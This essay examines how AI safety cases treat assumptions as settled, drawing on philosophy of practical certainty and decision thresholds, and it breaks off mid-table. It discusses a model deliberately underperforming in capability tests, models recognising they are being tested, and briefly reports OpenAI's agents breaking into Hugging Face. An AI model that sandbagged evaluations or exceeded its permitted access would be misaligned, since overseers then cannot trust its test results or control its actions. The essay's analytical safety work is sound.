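# Practical certainty in AI safety cases: when an assumption may be treated as settled and when it must be reopened

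## What a safety case assumes, and what treating an assumption as settled means

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Assurance in energy and transport had traditionally meant following fixed rules for product design. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that, after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push developers to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries have written safety cases for decades, and since 2024 AI developers and government institutes have been trying to adapt them to frontier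 AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day.

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, because its readers presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Typically the developer writes the case, an internal or outside reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead. Most practitioners think the method works, though Buhl and colleagues concede that little empirical evidence supports this and that some critics think safety cases give a false sense of assurance.

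Nobody can argue for every statement in a safety case. The statements its writers rely on without further support are its assumptions, and the writers often treat these as certain. Sometimes this is reasonable and sometimes it lets a bad case pass review, so it helps to identify the assumptions.

### The parts of the argument

The top claim in a safety case is the one its authors want the decision-maker to accept. The subclaims below it are the main reasons for believing it, and each may have subclaims of its own. The argument ends at the bottom in evidence, such as test results, or in assumptions.

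Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, add one more part, the sideclaim, which is a condition that must hold for a particular step of the argument to be sound. In their example, engineers test software, measure how much of the code the tests exercised, and conclude that the software contains no unreachable code. The conclusion follows only if they measured the code that the machine executes, not the source code that the programmers wrote.

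An invented example shows how the parts fit together. It is an inability argument, meaning an argument that an AI system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question.

| Part | Statement | Support inside the case |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | For the next twelve months the model, offered only through the developer's own interface, cannot carry out a cyberattack that shuts down a regional power grid, even if it tries | The two subclaims |
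| Subclaim 1 | The model cannot carry out such an attack today | A test report: no success in 200 attempts at a simulated attack |
| Subclaim 2 | A year of better prompts and tools will not give it the ability | A forecast based on past improvements |
| Effort assumption | The model did its best in the tests | None |
| Realism assumption | A model that fails the simulated attack would also fail the real one | None |
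| Custody assumption | The model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, stay with the developer, so nobody else can retrain it | None |

The test report shows only that the model failed 200 times. Concluding that the model cannot do the task is a separate step, and the effort and realism assumptions are side conditions on that step. The custody assumption is a side condition on the next step up, from the subclaims to the top claim, because the forecast covers better prompts and tools but not retraining by a thief.

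A statement can be both a side condition and an assumption, because the first term describes its role in the argument and the second describes how much support it has there. The developer could turn the effort assumption into a supported claim by adding experiments designed to catch a model that deliberately underperforms, but it would still be a side condition. Bloomfield and Rushby grant that one could write side conditions as ordinary premises, but they keep them separate because they are often the main source of the remaining doubt. That seems right for the example above, where a reviewer would probably dispute what the 200 failures mean far more than the count itself.

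### Credence, doubt and the chance of failure

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Doubt is one minus the credence. If a reviewer has a credence of 0.95 that the model did its best in the tests, her doubt is 0.05. Bloomfield and Rushby, who use the word "confidence" for credence, stress that these numbers are subjective judgments, preferably reached by consensus among assessors. For some assumptions, assessors can also use historical data, for instance to estimate the chance that several sensors fail on one mission.

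Doubt about a top claim is different from the probability that the system fails, but the two are easy to confuse because some top claims contain a failure probability. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. A developer who claims that the risk is below this threshold is making a statement about the system, and how strongly anyone should believe that statement needs a separate number.

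Suppose the reviewer's credence that the system meets the objective is 0.95. Her doubt of 0.05 does not mean a 5% chance of catastrophe, because the claim could be false and the system could still run for years without harm. But the doubt does feed into the overall risk. Say that the yearly chance of catastrophe is one in ten million if the claim is true and one in a thousand if it is false. Then the chance she should work with is

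0.95 × 0.0000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00005,

or about one in 20,000. This is some 500 times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the claim is wrong. The figure of one in a thousand is made up, but the pattern is common whenever a claim promises a very small risk.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the Challenger space shuttle disaster as their example of getting this wrong. Engineers were seriously worried about how the O-rings, the seals in the booster rockets, would hold up in the cold. Managers relied on numerical risk estimates that left too little room for the chance that the estimates themselves were wrong.

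### What settling an assumption does

A settled assumption is an assumption that people use as a plain premise, without recalculating its probability each time they use it. In terms of probability, they take it as given. Let C be the claim that the model cannot carry out the attack, E the 200 failures, A the effort assumption, and d the doubt about A once the test results are in. The full calculation is

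P(C given E) = (1 − d) × P(C given E and A) + d × P(C given E and not A).

Settling A means dropping the second half and using P(C given E and A) alone. The resulting error is d times the difference between the two conditional probabilities, so it can never exceed d. Suppose the claim has a probability of 0.98 if the model tried its best and 0.50 if it did not. Settling the assumption then overstates the credence in C by about half a percentage point if the doubt is 0.01, and by nearly ten points if the doubt is 0.2.

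The doubt must be assessed after the tests, which matters a good deal for the effort assumption. A model that was holding back would also fail 200 times out of 200. The test result that supports the claim of inability is therefore no evidence that the model was trying, and it may even make it somewhat more likely that the model was holding back.

People can treat an assumption as settled with or without good grounds. They are justified in doing so when the assumption is practically certain, meaning that any remaining doubt about it makes no difference to the decision at hand. An error of half a point may be harmless for one decision and disastrous for another.

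### What a settled assumption is not

Authors also state some assumptions only to limit what they are analysing. Buhl and colleagues include these in the scope of a safety case. Their sketch allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and tooling, plus a certain amount of further training, and requires a new safety case once improvements exceed those allowances. Stating such a condition does not mean claiming that it will hold. If it stops holding, the safety case no longer applies, but it has not been refuted.

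The custody assumption could be a stipulation or a settled assumption. As a stipulation, it turns the top claim into "the model is safe for as long as nobody steals the weights", and the board learns nothing about what happens if somebody does. As a settled assumption, it commits the authors to the view that theft is unlikely enough to ignore. If they write it as a stipulation and the board reads it as settled, the board approves a release based on a condition that no one has checked. A reviewer can guard against this by asking whether the decision still makes sense if the condition fails. If it does not, somebody has to defend the condition.

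Other assumptions go unnoticed. The grid example doesn't specify how many copies of the model an attacker might run at once, yet if the testers always ran a single copy, the argument depends on many copies together being no more capable than one. Nobody has assigned this assumption a credence, so it hasn't been settled in any useful sense, but it affects the calculation exactly as if it had a probability of 1. Buhl and colleagues claim that one advantage of safety cases is that they make such assumptions explicit. They give the example of safety frameworks, the company-wide policies in which developers set out how they will manage risk. These policies tend to take for granted that a system below certain capability thresholds poses no unacceptable risk, whereas a safety case has to argue for it.

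A settled assumption has not been proved. A mathematician can prove that an attack which needs five steps will fail if the attacker cannot do one of them. But we can't prove that real attacks on power grids need those five steps, and some doubt remains however many experts agree. Bloomfield and Rushby require safety arguments to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the assessment, and they say even this standard falls short of certainty. People who have settled an assumption must therefore be prepared to reopen it, which means withdrawing its settled status and assessing its probability again.

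### Why authors have to settle something

An assessor cannot avoid settling some assumptions by giving each one its own probability, because any probability she writes down is conditional on something else. To put a number on the effort assumption, she has to take it as given that the test logs are accurate. She can estimate the reliability of the logs too, but then she relies on the software that checked them, and so on. Bloomfield and Rushby also treat an assumption as settled in their method. They set to 1 the probability that a statement of what the testers measured is correct, given the evidence, on the grounds that such a statement should only report what the evidence is. They add that an assessor who disagrees can estimate this probability separately and include it as a further factor. This is a good model for settling an assumption because they state it openly, give a reason, and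 leave a way to undo it.

Reviewers also have limited time. Safety cases can be long, with analyses of the whole system and its components, and Buhl and colleagues list the capacity to review them among the main unsolved problems for frontier AI. If reviewers spend an hour checking the dates on log files, they have an hour less to check whether the model was trying. This explains why they must treat some assumptions as settled, but it doesn't justify settling any particular one. The assumptions that take longest to check, like the effort assumption, are often the ones that most need checking.

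### Safety cases for AI in 2025 and 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, began a research programme on safety cases in 2024. Its researchers have since published sketches and templates, including an inability argument about cyberattacks. In the institute's report *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases can help developers show decision-makers that their systems are safe, and they list open questions about how to write them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

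Feakins and colleagues at the University of York published a critique of this work in March 2026. They think AI researchers have borrowed the name and prestige of safety cases without much of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start a safety case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model just before release. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not merely because they don't crash in tests. A badly done safety case becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided.

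They also object to how some of the arguments are built. One published example places evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument in between. The missing argument is where the side conditions would be stated. If the developer in the grid example attached the test report directly to the top claim, nobody would need to write down the assumptions that the model was trying and that the simulation was realistic.

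The York paper acknowledges that earlier papers briefly mention the stages before and after release, and that the AI researchers do not set out to produce rubber stamps. Its comparison with aircraft is also imperfect. An engineer can often trace an aircraft's safety to particular design choices, but it is not clear that AI developers can do the same for a trained model. This weakens the analogy, but I think the complaint about missing arguments still holds, because it applies to any system.

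In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. On 28 September, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which moved the discussion to training. The paper proposes that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI treats as an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that anyone can yet make such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

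The guidelines cover alignment training (teaching the model to act as its developers intend), containment and monitoring. Several relate to assumptions like those in the grid example. Developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. That would replace part of the effort assumption with a measurement. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

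The proposal partly meets the York authors' demand for attention to development, but it leaves out deployment, both inside and outside the company. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls it a good aspirational list but doubts that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries, among other things, that it relies on listing the remaining risks. Such a list contains only the risks that somebody thought of, so it offers little protection against unnoticed assumptions.

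By 18 November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. No British law requires such measures. On the same day, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists the absence of "safety-proof evidence before release" among ten gaps in the country's arrangements. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary of the findings, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. So for now, the developer that wants to release a model also decides which assumptions about it to treat as settled. The committee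 wants a new regulator with the power to require independent verification.

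## Philosophical accounts of when a claim may be taken for granted

Moral certainty is the older name for a probability that falls short of proof but is high enough to act on. Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that practical decisions do not allow the certainty of mathematics. Around 1400 the French philosopher Jean Gerson used the Latin phrase *moralis certitudo* for a standard that would let people act in good conscience without first answering the sceptics. John Locke argued in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) that people need their understanding to conduct their lives, and would be at a loss if they acted only on certain knowledge, because there is so little of it. Lawyers later tied moral certainty to proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the phrase became ambiguous between strong evidence and a juror's firm conviction. Philosophers now distinguish the two. The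 Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* calls a person psychologically certain of a statement when she has no doubt about it, whatever her grounds, and calls the statement epistemically certain for her when her evidence entitles her to have no doubt.

### Doubt that makes no difference to the choice

Dustin Locke, a philosopher at Claremont McKenna College, argues in *Practical Certainty* (2015) that how probable a statement must be before people may take it for granted depends on the decision they face. In his view, they may simply assume the statement, instead of deliberating with its probability, when the difference between that probability and certainty is irrelevant to the decision. He calls such a statement practically certain. The probability is epistemic, meaning that it depends on the person's evidence, so a reviewer can't make a statement practically certain just by feeling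 sure of it.

Suppose a test team can start a run tonight or wait until morning, when a technician will confirm that the server has enough disk space. The evidence makes it 95% likely that it does. If there is enough space, starting tonight gains a day. If not, the run crashes and the team loses a day. Compared with waiting, starting tonight gains an average of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 days, so the team should start, just as it would if it were certain about the disk. It may as well assume there is enough space. Now suppose a crash would also destroy earlier results, so that the team would lose 30 days in all. The average gain from starting tonight is then 0.95 − 0.05 × 30 = −0.55 days, so the team should wait, although it would still start if it were certain. The claim that there is enough space is no longer practically certain, even though the evidence for it is the same.

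The obvious objection is that a statement can pass this test and still be almost certainly false. In *Certainty in Action*, Beddor imagines that Mindy has read the forecasts and thinks there is a 1% chance of snow tomorrow. Someone offers her a bet that pays $1,000,000 if it snows and costs her a penny if it doesn't. She should take it, because even a 1% chance of such a large prize makes the bet worth about $10,000 on average. She would also take it if she were certain of snow, so her 99% doubt makes no difference to her choice. Yet it would be absurd for her to assume that it will snow.

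This could happen in a safety case too. A board might install a cheap alarm whether it thought a break-in was certain or merely possible. That the decision is the same either way doesn't justify writing "there will be a break-in" into the argument, where somebody might later use it as a premise for something else. The natural fix is to require that the statement also be probable. In *An externalist decision theory for a pragmatic epistemology*, Kim treats a similar test as a necessary but not sufficient condition for knowledge.

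In practice, a reviewer who wants to find out whether her doubt about an assumption matters seems to need the same calculation that the assumption was supposed to save her from doing. She can avoid it if somebody has already worked out how much doubt is acceptable for a whole class of decisions.

### Accepting what is probable enough

In *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning*, the philosopher Henry Kyburg (2013) reserves the word "accept" for adding a statement to one's stock of knowledge and then using it as a premise or as evidence. Engineers routinely do this when they take the strength of a material as given, but someone who bets on heads has not accepted that the coin will land heads.

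Richard Braithwaite had earlier defined full belief in a statement as a disposition to act as if it were true whenever it matters. Isaac Levi and Sidney Morgenbesser refuted this definition with an example, which Kyburg retells in *Full Belief*. Someone is offered a bet that brings a paltry prize if a statement is true and death if it is false. No rational person who wants to live would accept this bet on a statement that could conceivably be false, so by Braithwaite's definition no rational person fully believes any such statement. Kyburg solves this by specifying the range of bets for which the belief has to hold.

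Kyburg (2013) gives the simplest example in *Probabilistic Acceptance*. If the ratio of possible loss to possible gain always lies between 1:3 and 3:1 in some class of decisions, a probability of 0.75 can be treated as 1 and a probability of 0.25 as 0. The best available bet against a statement then wins 3 units if the statement is false and loses 1 if it is true. When the statement has a probability of 0.75, the bet's expected value is 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0, and at any higher probability the bet loses on average. People facing these decisions therefore never have a reason to act against a statement with a probability of at least 0.75, so they can treat it as true. If the stakes run up to 99:1, the same reasoning gives a threshold of 0.99.

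Only the ratio matters here, not the total amount at stake. Kyburg discusses an apparent counterexample, that people would give monkeys a new vaccine on evidence that would not satisfy them for children, but he thinks it misleads us. He offers another example, in which an antibiotic cures a disease that pigs usually recover from anyway but that almost always kills the few humans who catch it. The probability that the drug is non-toxic is about 0.8 for both species. A doctor would give it to infected children, but a vet would not give it to infected pigs. The children's lives are the larger stake, but they are at risk with or without the drug, so a lower probability that it is non-toxic is enough.

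A probability is also relative to some evidence, which might itself be mistaken. Kyburg (1983), in *Rational Belief*, therefore uses two bodies of accepted statements. One contains the evidence and has a strict level of acceptance, say 0.999. The other contains what he calls practical certainties and has a lower level, say 0.99. A statement is a practical certainty if its probability relative to the evidence reaches the lower level. For example, if the evidence includes the statement that a coin lands heads between 49% and 51% of the time, the chance of seven heads in a row is at most 0.51⁷, or just under 0.009. At the 0.99 level, one may therefore take for granted that the next seven tosses will not all be heads.

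If someone questions the statement about the coin, that statement must itself qualify for acceptance relative to a still stricter body of evidence about how coins behave and how mints make them. In a safety case, this would let a colleague challenge the test logs without disrupting the whole argument.

The range of odds in a given context sets the level of probability a claim needs to be accepted. Kyburg suggests that ordinary life rarely involves gambles beyond 20 to 1, which gives a level of about 0.95. People buying insurance face odds of 100 or 1,000 to 1 and need 0.99 or 0.999, and public policy may be just as demanding. This was his answer to philosophers such as Fred Dretske, who objected that any threshold would be arbitrary. It also answers the case of Mindy, whose bet has odds of 100 million to one. No range of stakes could make a statement with a probability of 0.01 acceptable,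 because the level never drops below one half.

The level at which a claim is accepted also limits how small a probability based on it can meaningfully be. Kyburg points out that it makes no sense to bet at 1,000 to 1 on a probability that comes from a statistic accepted at a level of only 0.99. For the same reason, a promised yearly risk of one in ten million is not meaningful if the assumptions behind it are accepted only at 0.99.

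The account's weak point is the choice of class. If the class includes one decision with extreme stakes, hardly any claim is acceptable within it. An author can also describe the class narrowly enough to lower the level to whatever her evidence supports. Kyburg admitted that few people had thought about how to classify contexts, and added that an offer of enormous odds may itself move a person into a stricter context. His account then comes close to Locke's, because the single decision sets the level. He also tolerated a well-known oddity of his rule, which lets a person accept, for each ticket in a large lottery, that it will lose.

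### Knowledge and certainty as the standard

Neither account mentions knowledge, which many philosophers consider the obvious condition for taking a claim for granted. According to a proposal that Vollet (2024) describes as very influential, a person may rely on a statement in practical reasoning if and only if she knows it. John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley defended a version in 2008 that applies only to choices that depend on the statement.

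Their argument comes from how people criticise each other. Hannah and Sarah are looking for a restaurant where they have a booking. Hannah follows a hunch down a street on the left, which turns out to be wrong. Sarah can naturally complain that Hannah shouldn't have gone that way, since she didn't know the restaurant was there. Beddor thinks Locke's kind of account cannot explain why this complaint sounds natural, because the complaint is about what Hannah knew, not whether her doubt would have changed her choice.

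Jessica Brown noted that the restaurant example supports only half of the norm, that people may not rely on what they do not know. It is much less clear that knowing something is enough to rely on it. In one of Brown's cases, a surgeon knows that the left kidney is the one to remove but should still double-check before operating. Beddor retells an example by Baron Reed in which Hugo, who is well versed in Roman history, gets a jellybean for each right answer and a painful shock for each wrong one, and may also stay silent. Hugo knows that Caesar was born in 100 BC, but not with absolute certainty, so he should stay silent.

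Many defenders of the norm reply that a person can stop knowing something when the stakes become high, a view known as pragmatic encroachment. Kim illustrates it with Catherine, whose honest and reliable parents have told her that she was born in New York. She can write this on an employment form without checking. If a wrong answer meant death, she ought to check, and on this view she would no longer know where she was born, even though her evidence would be the same.

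Beddor finds this unconvincing, since Hugo could sensibly say afterwards that he knew the answer but wasn't absolutely sure and didn't want a shock. He thinks a case adapted from Roeber is decisive. A researcher offers you a keychain for picking true statements from a list of pairs. One pair is "Boethius wrote *The Consolations of Philosophy*" and "Either 1=1 or Boethius wrote *The Consolations of Philosophy*". You know both, but you should pick the second, because it cannot be false. Only a keychain is at stake, which is far too little to stop you knowing the first. Locke's test gets this case right, because your small doubt about Boethius affects what you should do. If you were certain, you could pick either statement.

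The other half of the norm has trouble with lucky true beliefs, which philosophers call Gettier cases. In Kim's example, Catherine's parents tell her she will receive an inheritance when she buys her first house. Her sister has secretly squandered the money, but a distant relative happens to have set aside another inheritance for the same occasion. Catherine doesn't know she will inherit, because she is right only by luck. Still, it seems quite appropriate for her to count on the inheritance when she decides whether to buy.

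Beddor responds to the cases where knowledge isn't enough with a stricter standard, arguing that a person may rely on a statement if and only if it is epistemically certain for her. Relying on a statement means leaving no room for doubt about it, so someone who still has doubts is relying on a different statement, such as that the first is extremely likely. The norm explains why Hugo should keep quiet and why people say "you shouldn't have used that needle; it wasn't certain that the needle was sterilized."

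The norm appears to imply that people may hardly ever assume anything, since so little is certain. Beddor answers that the standard for calling something certain varies with the conversation, and that much of what people know meets it in ordinary contexts. This is plausible, since few people hesitate to say they are certain that their car is in the garage. But it doesn't help much with a safety case. Given the same evidence, a developer could truthfully call an assumption certain while a regulator, speaking in a different context, truthfully called it uncertain. Somebody would still have to choose the standard, which the norm was meant to provide.

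### What happens to a belief when the stakes rise

Schulz (2021), in *Practical reasoning and degrees of outright belief*, describes Ada, who believes that her ID card is in her purse. When she is going to a bar, she relies on this belief and leaves the house without checking, but when she is going to the airport, she looks in the purse first. Her evidence is the same on both occasions, and her belief seems to be the same too.

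Schulz explains the difference by proposing that belief comes in degrees of strength, following a suggestion by Timothy Williamson. Someone believes a statement outright if she is willing to use it as a premise when the stakes are low, and the higher the stakes at which she is still willing, the stronger her belief. This strength is different from her credence, because someone can have a high credence without any outright belief. For example, she can be nearly sure that her lottery ticket will lose and still not throw it away before the draw. In Schulz's view, knowing a statement is enough to use it as a premise when little is at stake, but higher stakes require knowledge that meets stricter standards. He rejects the alternative that stronger belief requires knowing that one knows.

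His account explains Ada's behaviour well, but it implies that only the size of the stakes determines whether a claim may be taken for granted. The pair of statements about Boethius is a problem for this view, because the stakes are tiny and a person should still not rely on the weaker statement. Kyburg's antibiotic raises the opposite problem, at least if the stakes are measured by how much one could lose, because the stakes are then large and a person may still rely on the claim.

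Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder instead treat belief as a default. On Schulz's reading, believing a statement means being disposed to treat it as true in one's reasoning, and circumstances can override the disposition. On the way to the airport, Ada still believes that her card is in her purse, but she doesn't reason from it. The attraction of this view is that her beliefs don't change with her travel plans. Jennifer Nagel and Brian Weatherson, however, think that Ada may no longer count as believing it once the stakes are high. A more serious limitation here is that a default is a fact about how people think, so it doesn't help a reviewer decide whether she may rely on an assumption.

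In *Outright Belief* (2012), Wedgwood proposes that each person has two sets of credences. Theoretical credences track how much justification she has, and practical credences guide her decisions. On this view, to believe a statement outright is to be stably disposed to give it a practical credence of 1 for all normal practical purposes.

Wedgwood argues that decision theory requires people to treat some statements as certain. In Kim's example, Catherine is choosing between a train and a cab home from a museum. Her decision table has one column for traffic and one for no traffic, and in both columns the train means a long trip at a low cost. She is treating it as certain that the train will run, since the table has no column in which it doesn't. She can't have as much justification for that as for 1 + 1 = 2, so the certainty in her table can't be a record of her evidence.

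Practical credences need some link to theoretical ones. A homeowner with a practical credence of 1 that her house won't burn down would never buy fire insurance, however much theoretical doubt she had. The restriction to normal practical purposes presumably lets her lower her practical credence when she thinks about insurance. But Wedgwood's definition doesn't settle whether deciding to release a dangerous AI system counts as a normal practical purpose.

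Michael Bratman distinguished taking something for granted from believing it. According to Schulz, Bratman considers people who assume something they don't believe in order to simplify or speed up a decision, and people who set aside something they do believe because relying on it would be risky. Bratman calls the attitude they share "acceptance in a context". An engineer who designs a bridge as if every lane were full of lorries is right to accept something she doesn't believe. Bratman's account therefore allows conservative assumptions, which the accounts based on knowledge or certainty seem to forbid.

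Schulz objects that Bratman treats setting a belief aside and assuming something one doesn't believe as the same thing. Someone who sets a belief aside because of the risk needs a stronger belief before she can rely on it, while someone who assumes what she doesn't believe accepts a decision that may be second best. Safety reviewers have good reason to distinguish the two. If the bridge engineer is wrong about the lorries, the bridge is stronger than it needed to be, but an assumption made only to save time can be wrong in the dangerous direction.

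### Why not always keep the probability?

Richard Jeffrey thought that nobody needs to take anything for granted. Wedgwood counts him among the few philosophers who hold that, strictly speaking, there are no outright beliefs, only degrees of confidence, or "probabilities all the way down", as Jeffrey put it. A reviewer who follows him would assign a probability to the effort assumption and carry it through every later calculation. Treating the assumption as settled discards information, and when the doubt makes no difference, she would reach the same decision using the probability. The wider theory supports this approach, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* calls subjective probability, with its theory of rational decision, by far the dominant theory of practical rationality.

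Critics used to say that such a reviewer could never learn anything. The standard way to update on a piece of evidence E gives E a probability of 1, and once a statement has a probability of 1, no further updating of this kind can lower it. Jeffrey found a rule that avoids this. If an experience changes the probability of E to a new value P′(E), the probability of any other statement H becomes

P′(H) = P(H given E) × P′(E) + P(H given not E) × (1 − P′(E)).

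Suppose a blurred screenshot raises a reviewer's credence that the test settings were right from 0.7 to 0.9. She thinks the test result has a 0.95 probability of being reliable if the settings were right and 0.2 if they were wrong. Her credence that the result is reliable then rises from 0.725 to 0.875, even though she hasn't become certain of anything.

Kyburg concedes that a person or a machine could in principle keep everything it knows as degrees of belief. But he says that people don't work this way and have good reason not to, because life is too short to calculate a degree of belief for every statement, even supposing that such degrees exist. Kim agrees that flat beliefs, which have no degrees, are a simplification for reasoners with limited resources, and thinks the simplification is warranted only if it makes no practical difference.

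Taking a claim for granted saves work in a safety case, because anyone who assigns it a probability instead has to collect evidence for the number, defend it to reviewers and revise it when circumstances change. Better software does little to reduce that work. *Inference and Acceptance*, a commentary on Kyburg's work, cites research suggesting that reasoning with probabilities need not take more effort than reasoning with logic. That may well be true of the computation, but the computation is the easier part. Wedgwood's argument also counts against Jeffrey, because even the most careful calculation assumes that its list of possibilities is complete.

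Mueller (2021) holds that both methods are useful, but for different decisions. This seems right, and it preserves much of what Jeffrey wanted. A reviewer can estimate the probability of an assumption once, check that the doubt is small enough for the decision, and then reason as if the assumption were true. She should record the estimate, because the same doubt may be too large for the next decision.

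### One reviewer and one test environment

Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether to approve an AI system today. The engineers tested it in a simulated network, and she knows they configured the network correctly. She has read the settings herself, and an engineer she trusts has confirmed them. On this evidence, her credence that the configuration is correct is 0.999. If it were wrong, the tests would have missed a dangerous ability, and releasing the system would do $100 billion in damage. She could have the settings checked again, which would reveal any error and delay the release by a day at a cost of $100,000.

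If she approves without the check, the expected damage is 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million. That is a thousand times the cost of the delay, so she should order the check. If she were certain about the configuration, the check would waste money. May she assume that the configuration is correct?

| Account | May she assume it? | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Locke | No | Her doubt changes what she should do |
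| Kyburg | No, in any class of decisions that includes this one | A level of 0.999 covers stakes up to 999 to 1, and hers are about a million to one |
| Knowledge norm, if knowledge does not depend on stakes | Yes | She knows it |
| Knowledge norm with pragmatic encroachment | No | The stakes have destroyed her knowledge |
| Beddor | No, if the review sets a strict standard for "certain" | Her evidence leaves room for doubt |
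| Wedgwood | No, if a decision like this is outside normal practical purposes | Her practical credence should drop below 1 |
| Schulz | No, unless her knowledge meets a very strict standard | Ordinary knowledge is enough only when the stakes are low |
| Ross and Schroeder | By default yes, but the risk should override the default | She keeps her belief and stops reasoning from it |
| Bratman | She can set her belief aside | The risk in this context |
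| Jeffrey | No, and she never may | She should calculate with 0.999 |

Only the plain knowledge norm lets the reviewer skip the check, which is a strong objection to it. Defenders of pragmatic encroachment avoid this bad advice by denying that she knows, though the example assumes she does. But it is awkward to tell a reviewer with good evidence and a true belief that she doesn't know how the network was set up, and that she would know if less depended on it. She would much more naturally say that she knew and had it checked anyway.

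The accounts that agree about the check give different answers once the example changes. Suppose the system is meant to protect hospitals that are already under attack, so that a day's delay would cost $50 billion. Approving at once still has an expected cost of $100 million, far less than the cost of waiting. She should approve, as she would if she were certain that the configuration is correct, so on Locke's account she may assume that it is. On Kyburg's account she may too, as long as the class contains only decisions with a similar ratio. If Schulz's standard rises with the amount she could lose, she still may not assume it, because the stakes are even higher than before. This case has the same structure as the antibiotic example, and Locke's and Kyburg's accounts seem to handle it better. Kim also remarks that higher stakes don't always call for a higher standard, and that risk is a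 more useful notion than stakes.

Locke's and Kyburg's accounts differ on small decisions. That afternoon, the reviewer has to choose which of two diagrams of the network to print in an appendix, and a mistake would waste an hour. On Locke's account, she may now assume that the configuration is correct, though she could not assume it that morning. On Kyburg's account, she may not assume it if the relevant class includes every decision she makes during the review.

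Locke's answer is more sensible for a single decision-maker, provided that the statement is also probable. But a safety case has many readers, and they don't all face the same decision. The engineer who prints the diagram and the board that approves the release may both see the configuration listed as an assumption. Attaching a ratio to the assumption, as Kyburg does with beliefs, helps both of them. If the entry reads "accepted for stakes up to 999 to 1", the engineer can rely on it and the board can see that it needs the extra check.

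## Calculating how certain an assumption must be for a given decision

A label such as "accepted for stakes up to 999 to 1" needs a calculation to support it. Doctors have had one since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer described the therapeutic threshold, the probability of disease at which treating a patient and not treating her are equally good choices. The threshold varies by disease. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing*, doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before starting chemotherapy. The same calculation works for a safety case if "the patient has the disease" is replaced with "the assumption is true" and "treat" with "release the system".

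### Release or hold back

Suppose a developer can either release a model or hold it back, and the case for release relies on the effort assumption, that the model did its best in the tests. Call the doubt about this assumption d. Compared with holding back, release gains b if the assumption is true and loses L if it is false. On average, release therefore gains

(1 − d) × b − d × L.

Holding back gains nothing, because it is the point of comparison. Release is the better choice when (1 − d) × b is greater than d × L. Adding d × b to both sides gives b > d × (b + L), and dividing by b + L gives

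d < b/(b + L).

If b = 1 and L = 1,000, the doubt must be below 1/1,001, or about 0.001. If L rises to 1,000,000, the limit falls to about 0.000001. Only the ratio of L to b matters, as in Kyburg's account, so the developer can use any unit that measures both. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) derives the equivalent rule for doctors, who should treat when the probability of disease is at least L/(b + L).

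Both b and L are differences between two options. Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, compares two bets on a coin that has a 99% chance of landing heads. The first pays $1,000 on heads and costs $n on tails. The second pays $100 on heads and $1 on tails. Choosing the first bet over the second gains $900 on heads and loses $(n + 1) on tails. A doubt of 0.01 is small enough to ignore as long as n is no more than 89,099. If n is larger, a gambler who assumes heads will pick the wrong bet.

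When b is larger than L, as in Beddor's Mindy case, the formula allows a doubt of more than one half. Kim therefore also requires that the statement be more likely true than false.

L must be the average loss if the assumption is false, which may be far smaller than the worst possible loss. Suppose a model that held back in the tests would have a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. Then L is $1 billion. If the developer also divides the probability that the assumption is false by 100, because most such models would do no harm, it counts the 1% chance twice and sets a standard 100 times too lax. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) warn doctors about a similar mistake in *The threshold model revisited*. Doctors diagnose a recurrent blood clot only when a scan shows a new clot, so the clot can enter the calculation both as the disease and as the harm that treatment should prevent.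 Djulbegovic and colleagues avoid this by treating the patient's underlying condition as certain and calculating a threshold for the risk of a new clot.

### A cheap check raises the standard

The developer's third option is to run a perfect test, at cost c, that reveals before release whether the assumption is false. In the example, this test would be an experiment that always catches a model that is holding back.

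| Option | Result if the assumption is true | Result if it is false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
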